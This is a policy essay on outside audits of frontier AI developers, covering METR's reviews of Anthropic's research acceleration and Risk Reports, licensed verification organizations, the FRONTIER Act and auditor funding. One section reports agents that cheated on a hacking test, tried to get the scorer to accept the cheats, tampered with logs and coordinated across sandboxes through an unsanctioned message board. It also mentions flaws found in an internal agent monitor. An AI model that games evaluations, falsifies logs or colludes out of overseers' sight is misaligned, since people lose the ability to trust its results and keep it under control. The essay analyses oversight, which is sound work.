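People therefore need to check the AI's work, including the cases it did not flag. Suppose an AI tool reads 100,000 transcripts of a model's behavior and flags 500 as suspicious. Auditors could read all 500, plus a random 299 of the others. If they found no problems in the 299, they could be about 95% confident that the tool had missed problems in fewer than 1% of the unflagged transcripts. That could still leave almost 1,000 bad transcripts unread, so although the tool would save a great deal of reading, auditors could not use it to rule out a single disastrous act.

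## What have outside reviews of frontier developers found so far?

Outsiders have reviewed particular claims, risks and incidents at frontier developers, but none appears to have published an audit of whether a developer follows its whole safety framework. METR has done most of the work that comes close to such an audit.

METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on what particular models can do, going back to March 2023. Developers took part in 12 of them. The other three covered Chinese models with downloadable weights, which METR could test without permission. All 15 are model evaluations rather than audits. METR's reviews of companies' risk reports and its investigations inside their offices are closer to audits.

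### The promised compliance reviews

Anthropic and G42 both promised outside reviews of their compliance, but as of early December 2026, neither appears to have published the results of one. In October 2024, Anthropic promised a review about once a year. It rewrote its policy 16 months later, so at least one review should have been due by then. G42's framework already included its promise when Stelling and colleagues graded it in 2025, so the company's first annual audit should be finished or nearly finished.

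Both companies may have kept their word, since a promise to commission a review doesn't require them to publish it. But outsiders can't tell whether an unpublished review took place, and they gain no assurance from one they can't see.

More recently, in a September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave embedded evaluators the job of verifying "adherence to safety practices and commitments". Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) makes a similar point about what such evaluators can do, but the tasks it names for Accenture are testing models and their safeguards and assessing alignment. METR's published work at Anthropic has not been a compliance audit either.

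### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

In the deepest of these reviews, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR tried to determine how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The answer matters because Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at an AI-driven doubling of the pace of progress.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time employees at Anthropic between mid-August and late October, or roughly half a person-year. METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR also saw scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one.

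The main public evidence comes from an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other methods of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Possible reasons include that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

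METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as in the earlier period, at least on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Access to unreleased models affected the result. Mowshowitz reports that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Someone who saw only Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once but otherwise continued at the same pace as before.

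Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could describe only the kinds of evidence redacted, which included estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, and details of the bottlenecks that might slow research down. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a serious reason, since an account of how Anthropic doubled its pace might help a rival do the same. METR still acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

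Anthropic also withdrew METR's planned check of how the company divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. It did so midway through the assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion. This seems a worse limitation than the redactions. The division of computing power can largely be checked against records, so this was probably the part of the project most like an audit. A company that can withdraw a check midway could also do so because it expects an unfavorable result.

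### What Anthropic told the public in August

On the same day, METR published a review that compared a public claim from Anthropic's August Risk Report with private evidence, as an audit would. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported at the time that Anthropic believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

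*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it thought this figure was more likely to be too high than too low. But it also wrote that the overall acceleration might plausibly exceed a factor of two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

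Anthropic's public wording was accurate if the true figure was 1.97. But readers would have thought the company was safely below the policy's threshold of two, which it had almost reached. METR was right to call this an understatement, though a modest one. Anthropic deserves some credit, because METR could only find the discrepancy by reading a document Anthropic had given it.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, writing that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

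On November 10, five days after METR published, Anthropic announced in an amended S-1, the filing for its stock-market listing, that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this because the threshold covers both expected and observed acceleration.

A compliance auditor would still want to know when Anthropic first expected to double its pace. The date matters because the policy's plan for outside review of Risk Reports becomes firmer once the company has met the threshold. The benchmark data can't establish the date, since the confidence interval includes values above and below two. Dated internal forecasts might, and METR saw some forecasts, but Anthropic redacted the details.

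METR had found larger problems in the same section of the previous Risk Report, from February. In May, METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the way Anthropic framed the questions. METR's earlier research had also found that people's answers to such surveys are poorly calibrated. In its argument, Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. By November, METR estimated that something like this was happening.

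### The break-in at Hugging Face

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in examined an incident rather than a developer's claim. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a repost of METR's summary, names the investigators as Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. OpenAI had planned for them to spend two days on site but invited them back twice to examine more data, for six days in total. They used about $400,000 worth of tokens at OpenAI's expense, which is as much as Brundage and colleagues expect an entire AAL-1 audit to cost.

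According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings, within four hours the agents had developed a cheat that worked on every task in ExploitGym, the hacking test they were taking. They then spent days trying to get the scoring software to accept their cheats, and some tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents, each in its own sandbox (an environment meant to isolate it), used an unsanctioned message board.

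This is good evidence about how the agents behaved, and it shows that OpenAI's sandboxes did not keep them apart. But the investigators could not establish whether OpenAI had followed its framework, because that would have required knowing which alerts staff received, when they read them, and who decided to let the evaluation continue. OpenAI also set the review period, July 7 to 13, so the report can't show whether the break-in was part of a longer pattern. The investigators could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI says its own researchers couldn't use either. They also did not check the two-week training pause that OpenAI later attributed to the incident.

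METR and Redwood tested one of OpenAI's controls more directly in a separate three-week exercise, which Bot Mutiny also covers. They found vulnerabilities in the system that monitored OpenAI's internal AI agents up to July 21. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its production systems. METR has not verified this, which an auditor following up on findings would have done by testing the patches.

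### How these reviews compare with a compliance audit

METR calls its work assessments, reviews and investigations. It never promised audits, so it would be unfair to fault it for not producing them. Comparing its work with an audit still shows what remains to be done.

| Review | Criterion | Evidence | Conclusion | What a compliance audit would add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic's research speed** (METR, November 2026) | None; METR estimated a quantity | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Progress is about twice as fast, with high uncertainty | A check of what Anthropic's policy required as a result, and whether staff did it |
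| **Research section of Anthropic's August Risk Report** (METR, November 2026) | Anthropic's claims and its early warning threshold | The private report and other internal data | Risk was low, but Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold | The date of the crossing and what Anthropic did next |
| **Research section of Anthropic's February Risk Report** (METR, May 2026) | Anthropic's argument | The report and some non-public evidence | The report did not adequately support its conclusion | A check of whether the report met the policy's requirements |
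| **Hugging Face break-in** (METR and Redwood Research, August 2026) | None; the investigators reconstructed events | Records of agents' behavior; six days on site | Agents shared cheats and coordinated the attack | OpenAI's decisions, compared with its framework |
| **Promised compliance reviews** (Anthropic and G42) | The company's framework | Unknown | None published | Any public result |

METR's two reviews of the research sections come closest to an audit, because they have a criterion, private evidence and a published conclusion. But the criterion is mostly whether Anthropic's argument holds up, so they resemble reviews of a developer's reasoning, which could be a category between compliance audits and adequacy assessments. METR's other two projects had no criterion that a company could pass or fail.

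Another weakness of the evidence is that METR mostly worked from what the companies gave it. Its published methods include nothing like Alder's auditor starting from the access logs. After its first review of an Anthropic risk report, in 2025, METR acknowledged that its practices would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review. That limitation is reasonable for a pilot, but a favorable conclusion therefore gives much less assurance against deliberate concealment than against honest mistakes.

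Nobody has to act on the conclusions of these reviews. METR publishes its reviews publicly, which is better than sending them only to the company's board, but a company that disagrees with METR can continue as before. Under the Illinois law, by contrast, the attorney general will receive each audit report and can sue.

### Who controls what the public reads

Before October 2026, Anthropic could stop METR from publishing a review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could veto their review or redact any part of it. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal Risk Report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions before publishing.

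Anthropic seems to have behaved well here, but a veto is a bad arrangement even if the company never uses it. Suppose METR wrote ten reviews and a company blocked the two harshest. Readers would see eight fairly favorable reviews and have no way of knowing about the others.

The terms of METR's November reviews were better. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted information. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require redactions of some sensitive findings.

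The heavy redactions in November were unusual. In its review, METR (2025) judged Anthropic's redactions justified on balance. For its spring 2026 exercise on the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR reported that, apart from the redactions marked in the text, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. It reported the same about the Hugging Face investigation.

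The subject matter probably explains the difference. Anthropic wrote in October that it could not publish some commercially sensitive information about compute and training, and the assessment of its research speed contained a lot of this information. Most compliance findings should need fewer redactions, because details such as the date a safety officer approved a model are of little use to a rival. The exceptions will be findings about commitments that depend on how fast a company is progressing, such as Anthropic's threshold.

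Companies can also undermine a review by changing the document afterward. Unless the reviewer promises to review material changes, it can end up vouching for text it has never read. In March, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Only the first was public, and METR expected Anthropic to update the public text to match the second. METR promised a new review if the update differed in ways that materially affected its opinions.

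### Whether METR will criticize its hosts

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has close personal ties to AI developers and too few staff, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. METR itself discloses the ties, including that it works from a shared research center that hosts some AI lab staff. During the November assessment, one team member discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

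METR's record since Gyges wrote in September is evidence against the suspicion that it will just go along with Anthropic. In its May review, METR rejected an argument outright. It later publicly contradicted a claim in the August Risk Report, two weeks after Anthropic's stock-market filing and two weeks before the shares began trading. It also told readers how much evidence the company had redacted.

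The point about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic dropped the check of its computing power and METR could only report that it had done so. METR also criticized redactions, even though it acknowledged that doing so could affect its future access to companies. A reviewer with less confidence or fewer other projects might not criticize them.

In these reviews, METR has not yet had to tell a company, days before a launch, that its new model was too dangerous to release, which would be the hardest test of its independence. It agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low, and it published its criticisms of both Risk Reports months after Anthropic wrote the reports.

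## Should governments license private auditors and let them compete?

When Anthropic withdrew part of METR's assessment, METR could tell the public but had no legal right to continue. A government could give private auditors such rights by licensing them and requiring developers to hire one. If it licensed several, they would compete for the developers' business, which might lead them to invent better ways of checking AI systems, but might also make them more lenient with the developers that hire them.

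### How a regulatory market would work

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposes such a system. Jack Clark worked at OpenAI at the time and later co-founded Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar. The government would choose the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators that can show their methods achieve it. Every company in the field would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, but could choose which one and switch between them. The regulator would set requirements, monitor the company and, if the government authorized it, collect fines. An Illinois auditor, by contrast, can only recommend improvements. The government would audit the private regulators and could suspend or revoke their licenses.

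Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, sketched how licensing competing auditors could reduce the risk that someone uses a frontier model to make a biological weapon. The government would set a date by which every frontier developer had to hire a licensed red-teaming company. A group of experts would judge license applicants on the general principle that their methods must justify high confidence that a model won't help non-state actors produce certain toxins. One applicant might train an AI to search for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, while another might rely on experienced biologists. If both satisfied the experts, they would compete on cost and efficiency. The experts would keep re-evaluating the licensees and make the principle more specific as the science improved.

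The proposal responds to two problems, which Hadfield and Clark call a technical deficit and a democratic deficit. The technical deficit is that governments can't turn broad goals into workable tests fast enough. As an early sign of the gap in resources, they noted that Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $16.5 billion on research and development in 2017, while the entire budget of the US National Science Foundation was about $6 billion. The democratic deficit arises because governments often leave the details to standards bodies, whose committees consist mostly of employees of the companies that will adopt the standards. The public can't easily read the standards either. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for 14 AI standards, under a license that forbade them to share copies. In a regulatory market, elected governments would make the value judgments and private firms would invest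 in the methods.

Hadfield and Clark's argument about investment is plausible, since METR and Apollo Research developed much of their expertise outside government. But they go too far in suggesting that public employees are not suited to inventing this kind of technology, because British and American government institutes have already found safety problems that developers fixed before release.

A regulatory market could also span several countries, since each could license the same private regulator. Clark and Hadfield point to a program in which Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the US accept a single audit of a medical device manufacturer. Between January 2017 and August 2018, the number of manufacturers taking part grew from 222 to 2,711. This growth shows that manufacturers like having one audit instead of five, but it doesn't show whether their devices became safer. AI developers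 would probably welcome the same arrangement if Congress and several states each required an audit.

### Would developers hire the most lenient regulator?

Suppose Alder, the imaginary developer, can choose between two licensed regulators. One usually finds problems that delay a launch by three weeks, and the other usually approves a model in three days. Both give Alder the same legal permission to release. If Alder's rivals hire the faster regulator, Alder has a strong reason to do so too, and the stricter one must relax its standards or lose customers. Clark and Hadfield acknowledge that without strong government oversight, private regulators may compete only by lowering their standards.

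Supporters of licensing answer that private regulators couldn't win customers by offering less safety, because every licensee must achieve the outcome the government has set. A private regulator would also have a reason to report a competitor that cheated. But this works only if officials can tell how well each private regulator is doing. They could compare crash rates for self-driving cars, but catastrophes are so rare that there is almost nothing to compare. If a lenient regulator allowed a 1% chance of catastrophe each year and a strict one allowed 0.1%, the lenient one would still have about a 90% chance of going ten years without a catastrophe.

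Officials would therefore have to judge the regulators' methods instead of their results, which takes much of the expertise that governments lack. Hadfield and Clark concede that governments would still need to recruit technical experts, but they hope that overseeing perhaps five or ten regulators would be easier than overseeing 1,000 companies. That argument is a good one when applied to AI used in banking or hiring, but not when applied to frontier AI, which has only a handful of leading developers. Officials might have to oversee as many regulators as there are companies. Hadfield and Clark also warn that two or three companies are too few to sustain a competitive market in regulation.

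Some supporters think reputation would keep private auditors honest. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* makes this argument with the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving the books of Enron, an energy company that had committed fraud. The threat of collapse surely makes auditors more careful, but it didn't stop Andersen. Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay, provide more direct evidence against relying on reputation. Clark and Hadfield cite research on Standard & Poor's, one of the two agencies that dominate the market. After errors damaged its reputation, it recovered by issuing more optimistic ratings than its competitors.

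Licensing several regulators doesn't guarantee competition. England and Wales reformed the regulation of lawyers in 2007 and had nine approved regulators when Clark and Hadfield wrote. But each mostly oversees one profession, such as solicitors or barristers, so a lawyer who wanted a different regulator would have to retrain. The regulators have therefore had little reason to improve their methods. A frontier developer could switch regulators more easily than a lawyer can, but the new regulator would still need security checks and months to learn the company's systems.

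### What would keep a private regulator vigilant?

In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) used a mathematical model to test how a government could motivate private regulators. In the model, 50 regulators and 50 AI companies gradually copy their most successful peers. The companies race to bring new AI capabilities to market, and a company that skips safety work moves faster but risks a disaster.

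Each regulator chooses to be strict or lax. In the main example, a strict regulator spends one unit of money on better tools and staff, and catches an unsafe company 60% of the time. A lax regulator spends nothing and catches nobody. Regulators force the companies they catch to slow to half the speed of a safe company. Companies can see how strict their regulator is before deciding how to behave.

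Bova and colleagues compared two ways for a government to pay regulators:

- **Bounty:** The regulator is paid only for catching an unsafe company.
- **Vigilant incentive:** The regulator keeps its payment unless it fails to catch an unsafe company.

With a payment of 1.2 units per company, their formulas give a regulator these average profits.

| How companies behave | Bounty: strict regulator | Bounty: lax regulator | Vigilant: strict regulator | Vigilant: lax regulator |
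|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator is strict | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bottom row explains the main result. When a strict regulator deters companies from skipping safety work, it has nobody to catch, so under a bounty it loses the money it spent on tools. Regulators then learn to be lax, and companies go back to skipping safety work. Under the vigilant incentive, the strict regulator is still paid when it deters companies, while a lax regulator loses its payment if it fails to catch those that skip safety work.

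The payment has to be large enough to cover the cost of being strict. If *c* is that cost and *p* is a lax regulator's chance of catching an unsafe company, the payment *g* must satisfy:

*g* > *c* / (1 − *p*²)

With *c* = 1 and *p* = 0, any payment above 1 is enough. If lax regulators caught half of unsafe companies, they would lose their payments less often, so the payment would have to exceed 1.33.

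Vigilant incentives made many more companies safe in the simulations, but not all of them. One reason, shown in the top row, is that once companies are always safe, a lax regulator earns more than a strict one, so regulators become lax and some companies become unsafe again.

Bova and colleagues also compared the market with a government regulator that was just as good at catching unsafe companies. The government regulator prevented more unsafe behavior, but it also slowed companies down when the risk was low and society would have preferred faster progress. Private regulators tended to stop investing in those cases, so Bova and colleagues judged the market better overall. However, they found that overregulation matters much less when an AI disaster would do great harm to people outside the company. Catastrophic risks fit that description, so their model supports private regulators less strongly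 for frontier AI than for ordinary AI products. Private regulators might still be the better choice if competition made them better at detecting danger, but this comparison assumed both kinds of regulator were equally good at it.

The model can't show whether developers would seek out lenient regulators, because it assigns each company a regulator. Bova and colleagues expect that, in a free market, companies would pay more to regulators they thought would judge them favorably. The model also assumes that the government eventually discovers what a lax regulator missed, which would require the government to have capable inspectors of its own. And a few frontier developers with large legal teams may not learn by imitation as the model's 50 companies do. Despite these limits, the lesson still holds that a government should penalize regulators for missing dangers, not only pay them for catching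 offenders.

### The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers

Section 5 of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create a federal market for licensed private auditors. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) for their adequacy assessments. This duty would begin a year after the government first licensed an IVO with the capacity to do the work, so it would never begin if no organization qualified.

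An applicant for a license would have to submit a plan describing its tests and methods, how it would keep them up to date, and how it would check that developers corrected problems. The Under Secretary for AI Security could approve the application only after finding that every element of the plan was adequate and that the applicant was independent of the AI industry. Applicants could propose different methods, as Clark and Hadfield intended. Specialists such as METR and Apollo, which have close ties to developers, could have difficulty passing the independence test, so whether they qualified would depend largely on how the Under Secretary interpreted it.

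The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's license for reasons that include a materially misleading plan, obsolete methods or a loss of independence. Most importantly, the IVO would lose its license if a model it had verified failed to keep catastrophic risk acceptably low, unless it could show that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer was to blame for not carrying it out. This resembles a vigilant incentive, since an IVO would risk its business by missing a danger but would earn no bonus for finding one.

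The threat to revoke an IVO's license is only credible if the developers it serves can switch to another. Suppose the government licensed two IVOs and each served three developers. If it revoked one license, three companies would need a new IVO, and the remaining one might not have enough staff to take them on. Clark and Hadfield saw a similar problem with credit ratings, which so many financial rules relied on that regulators could not credibly threaten to withdraw an agency's approval. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, to report every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and their independence. These reports could warn Congress of a shortage, but section 5 does not limit an IVO's market share or include rules to make switching easier.

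The bill also leaves IVOs with a difficult value judgment. It defines risk mitigation as acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of each. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a million people would cause an average of 1,000 deaths. If it would also speed up medical research enough to save 2,000 lives, an IVO could conclude that it passed. Many people would reject that bargain, especially if the people at risk were not the ones who would benefit. Hadfield and Clark want democratic governments to make this kind of choice. The Under Secretary could limit IVOs' discretion by setting minimum requirements for assessments, and should do so before licensing anyone.

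### Reporting to the government

An IVO would have to report at least every six months, and could report more often if it thought the risks required it. It would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. This is a valuable protection because officials would not have to wait for the developer's 14-day response or the developer's summary of the findings. The bill doesn't forbid the IVO from showing the developer a draft earlier, which would help the IVO correct errors.

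The 72-hour period for referring an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce would begin when the IVO concluded that the risk existed, not when it first saw evidence. A cautious IVO might spend two weeks confirming an alarming result while the developer kept using the model. The Under Secretary could shorten this delay by requiring IVOs to report serious preliminary evidence as well.

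### Who can sue if the verifier was wrong?

Under the bill, victims of a catastrophe could sue the IVO that had assessed the model only for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's willful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that had met its obligations under section 5 and followed the government's rules would be immune even from that claim. Victims also couldn't demand internal documents before the IVO had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case.

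There is a good argument for giving IVOs some protection from liability. A catastrophe could cause billions of dollars in damage, far more than a small nonprofit could pay, and insurers might refuse to cover it. Without immunity, the most capable evaluators might decline to become IVOs, or might write reports too cautious to be useful.

The immunity still goes too far. Suppose an IVO deliberately left a dangerous test result out of its report, and the model later carried out a cyberattack that cost businesses $2 billion but injured nobody. Those businesses couldn't sue the IVO, even if they could prove it lied. The bill forbids IVOs from knowingly making material misrepresentations, but the fines in section 5 apply only to developers, so the main penalty would be losing the license. Clark and Hadfield say legal protection helped credit rating agencies escape accountability before the 2008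 financial crisis. IVOs would at least face government oversight, which those agencies largely avoided. Congress could keep the immunity for honest mistakes and remove it for deliberate deception, whatever kind of harm follows.

Section 5 gives developers no protection, but *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a voluntary system that would shield them from some lawsuits. A government commission would license several private bodies to set standards and certify developers. A certified developer could not be sued for harm that other people caused by misusing its models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The private body could withdraw this protection from a developer that broke its rules.

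Protecting certified developers from lawsuits over misuse of their models would give them a reason to accept outside scrutiny even if no law required it. Developers can't foresee every misuse, and a single federal system would spare them different liability rules in each state. But the protection would also give them more reason to choose a lenient certifier, because a certificate that was easier to get would protect them just as well in court. People harmed by misuse would lose the right to sue over ordinary negligence, although they had no say in choosing the certifier. A legislature willing to make assessment compulsory doesn't need to offer developers this incentive.

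### How California's bill changed

California considered a similar exchange in SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in February 2025. Legiplex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes an early version in which private multistakeholder regulatory organizations (MROs) would certify AI systems, and certification could help protect developers in civil lawsuits involving those systems.

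By January 2026, the bill dealt with IVOs and a new state commission on AI standards and safety, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). The analysis names Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes IVOs, as the bill's source. A later version, which the California Assembly analyzed, covered both audits of compliance with state law and assessments against an "advanced safety standard". Governor Gavin Newsom signed a simpler law on September 9. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the law defines a covered audit as an assessment of the controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. That definition is closer to a compliance audit than to an adequacy assessment.

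The final law lets a state agency designate organizations as IVOs if they show expertise, independence and documented methods, but it does not require any developer to hire one (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*). It also appears to drop the liability protection. That is good for people whom AI might harm, but it gives developers less reason to hire an IVO. Demand will have to come from customers, insurers or later laws.

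Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day. It requires the agency to set up a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and bars unregistered auditors from doing covered audits from that date. CIO Dive reports that the registry will come with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them because national and international standards are still developing, and California's could add to the number of differing rules. For now, the burden falls mostly on auditors, since developers don't have to hire them. But if registration is slow or expensive, it could reduce the supply of auditors, which is already too small.

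Other states have been more tentative. Virginia's HB 797, enacted in April 2026, directs a legislative commission to study whether the state should license IVOs. The Transparency Coalition expects that legislators could consider a licensing bill in early 2027. Kalkar and colleagues report that Connecticut has launched a pilot program with up to five IVOs, and that a bill in Ohio would create a voluntary license.

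Starting small seems wise while nobody knows how well IVOs work. Kalkar and colleagues, who work for organizations involved in AI evaluation, worry that enthusiasm for IVOs has grown faster than the work of designing them. They cite a poll in which 67% of Americans had a positive impression of IVOs. The poll came from Fathom, which was also behind SB 813, and few respondents can have known much about how an IVO would operate.

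Kalkar and colleagues also object that current plans focus on catastrophic risks from frontier models. They want IVOs to also examine how organizations use AI, because a model that drafts emails may need no assessment until an employer uses it to screen job applicants. They are right that testing the model alone can't show whether the hiring process is fair. But few people can judge catastrophic risk, and most of them are not experts on hiring. It would make more sense to license different organizations for the two kinds of assessment.

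### One standards body instead of several licensees

In July 2026, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed a different design, which Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, describes as a US-led standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private, federally supervised organization that writes rules for American brokerage firms, inspects the firms and disciplines violators. By September, leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release.

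If a single body did all the audits, developers could not shop for a lenient assessor. The body could also bring scarce experts together instead of making several IVOs bid for the same biologist, and its results would be easier to compare. But if it relied on a poor test, every developer would be assessed with it, and there would be no competitor with a reason to expose the problem.

The greater danger is that the companies would control the body. Clark and Hadfield cite a 2001 British government review of lawyers' self-regulation, which found that the professions were "run by producers largely on behalf of producers". A federal agency could reduce this risk by approving the body's rules and keeping developers' employees from controlling its board. The body would also need legal powers over companies that didn't want to join.

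Developers would still need compliance audits, because the body would only test models. Its test results also wouldn't force a company to act. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change companies' behavior without other tools, including a requirement that companies fix the deficiencies testers find. The FRONTIER Act includes some of these tools, such as deadlines for responding and the power to suspend a model.

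A government could also combine the two designs by licensing several IVOs and having one public body test them. The body could give each IVO a model with planted flaws, such as a weakened filter or a hidden dangerous ability, and compare what they found. Officials would then have some evidence about which IVOs were lenient without waiting for a catastrophe. IVOs would probably work harder on an audit they knew was a test, so the body should plant some flaws in real assignments, with the developer's cooperation.

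## Who should pay auditors, and what keeps them independent?

An auditor is independent when nobody with a stake in the conclusion can reward or punish the auditor for it. A developer that hires its own auditor can do both, because it decides whether to hire the same firm again. Companies in other industries normally hire their own auditors too. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that audited companies hired their auditors directly in every market they knew of.

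### Six ways to pay for an audit

| Who pays | Who can reward or punish the auditor | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer, which also chooses the auditor** | The developer | Lenient auditors win more work |
| **The developer, but another body assigns the auditor** | The assigning body | The developer can still make the auditor's work easy or hard |
| **All developers, through a levy that fills a common pool** | Whoever runs the pool | An industry association might run it |
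| **Government** | Officials, and legislators who set the budget | Political pressure |
| **Insurers or investors** | The insurer or investor | They don't bear all the harm that the public would |
| **Philanthropic donors** | The donors | Donors can stop giving, and some have ties to developers |

A developer that chooses its own auditor has good reason to prefer a lenient one. Cooley, a law firm that advises technology companies, warns that an Illinois audit report could become a roadmap for regulators and evidence for lawsuits. Banning fees that depend on the result helps only a little because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, an auditor paid in full for a harsh report might still expect to lose future work.

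Losing one client hurts a small auditor most, and Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* notes that many organizations that assess AI are small. In other fields, auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence once it provides 10% or 15% of their annual fees. Frontier AI has too few developers for a specialist auditor to stay below those limits. Even if one firm audited all six signatories of the White House accord for equal fees, each developer would provide about 17% of the firm's revenue. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that audit firms could also serve other kinds of clients.

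If a public body assigned the auditor and fixed the fee, the developer would pay the same amount but could not dismiss an auditor for criticizing it. The body would have to set the fee high enough to keep the auditor from cutting corners. If the auditor set the fee instead, the developer would have to pay whatever it charged because it could not hire another auditor.

Under a levy, developers would not pay their own auditors directly. It would also be cheap. Suppose six developers each needed a $3 million audit every year, for a total of $18 million. The FRONTIER Act's category for the largest developers starts at $10 billion of AI spending over three years, so six companies at that minimum would spend a combined $20 billion a year. A levy of 0.09% of that spending would cover the audits.

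Government funding would make auditors financially independent of the companies but leave them exposed to political pressure. An administration that wanted faster AI development could cut the auditors' budget after a critical report, and an administration that disliked a particular company could press for a harsh report on it. A levy would carry the same risk if officials controlled the money it raised. Fixing the budget for several years at a time would reduce the risk.

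Brundage and colleagues think having insurers pay auditors deserves particular attention, because insurers lose money when they underestimate a risk. This argument is good for ordinary losses but weaker for catastrophes. An insurer whose policy pays out at most $500 million loses the same amount whether an accident costs $1 billion or $100 billion. It also has little reason to care about a developer's broken promise that doesn't affect its expected claims.

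Investors want accurate information before they buy shares, but once they own them they may prefer good news. There is some evidence that it matters whether investors or companies pay. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake.

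Donations support much of the current third-party work on frontier models. METR relies on them but says on its fundraising page that it does not accept donations made by frontier AI company employees or at their direction. AVERI, the research institute that promotes frontier audits, does have donors who work at frontier developers. Philanthropy can pay for pilots, but legally required annual audits need funding that does not depend on donors' continued interest.

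### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits the factory three times, measures pollution in its air emissions and wastewater, and reports to the factory and the state regulator.

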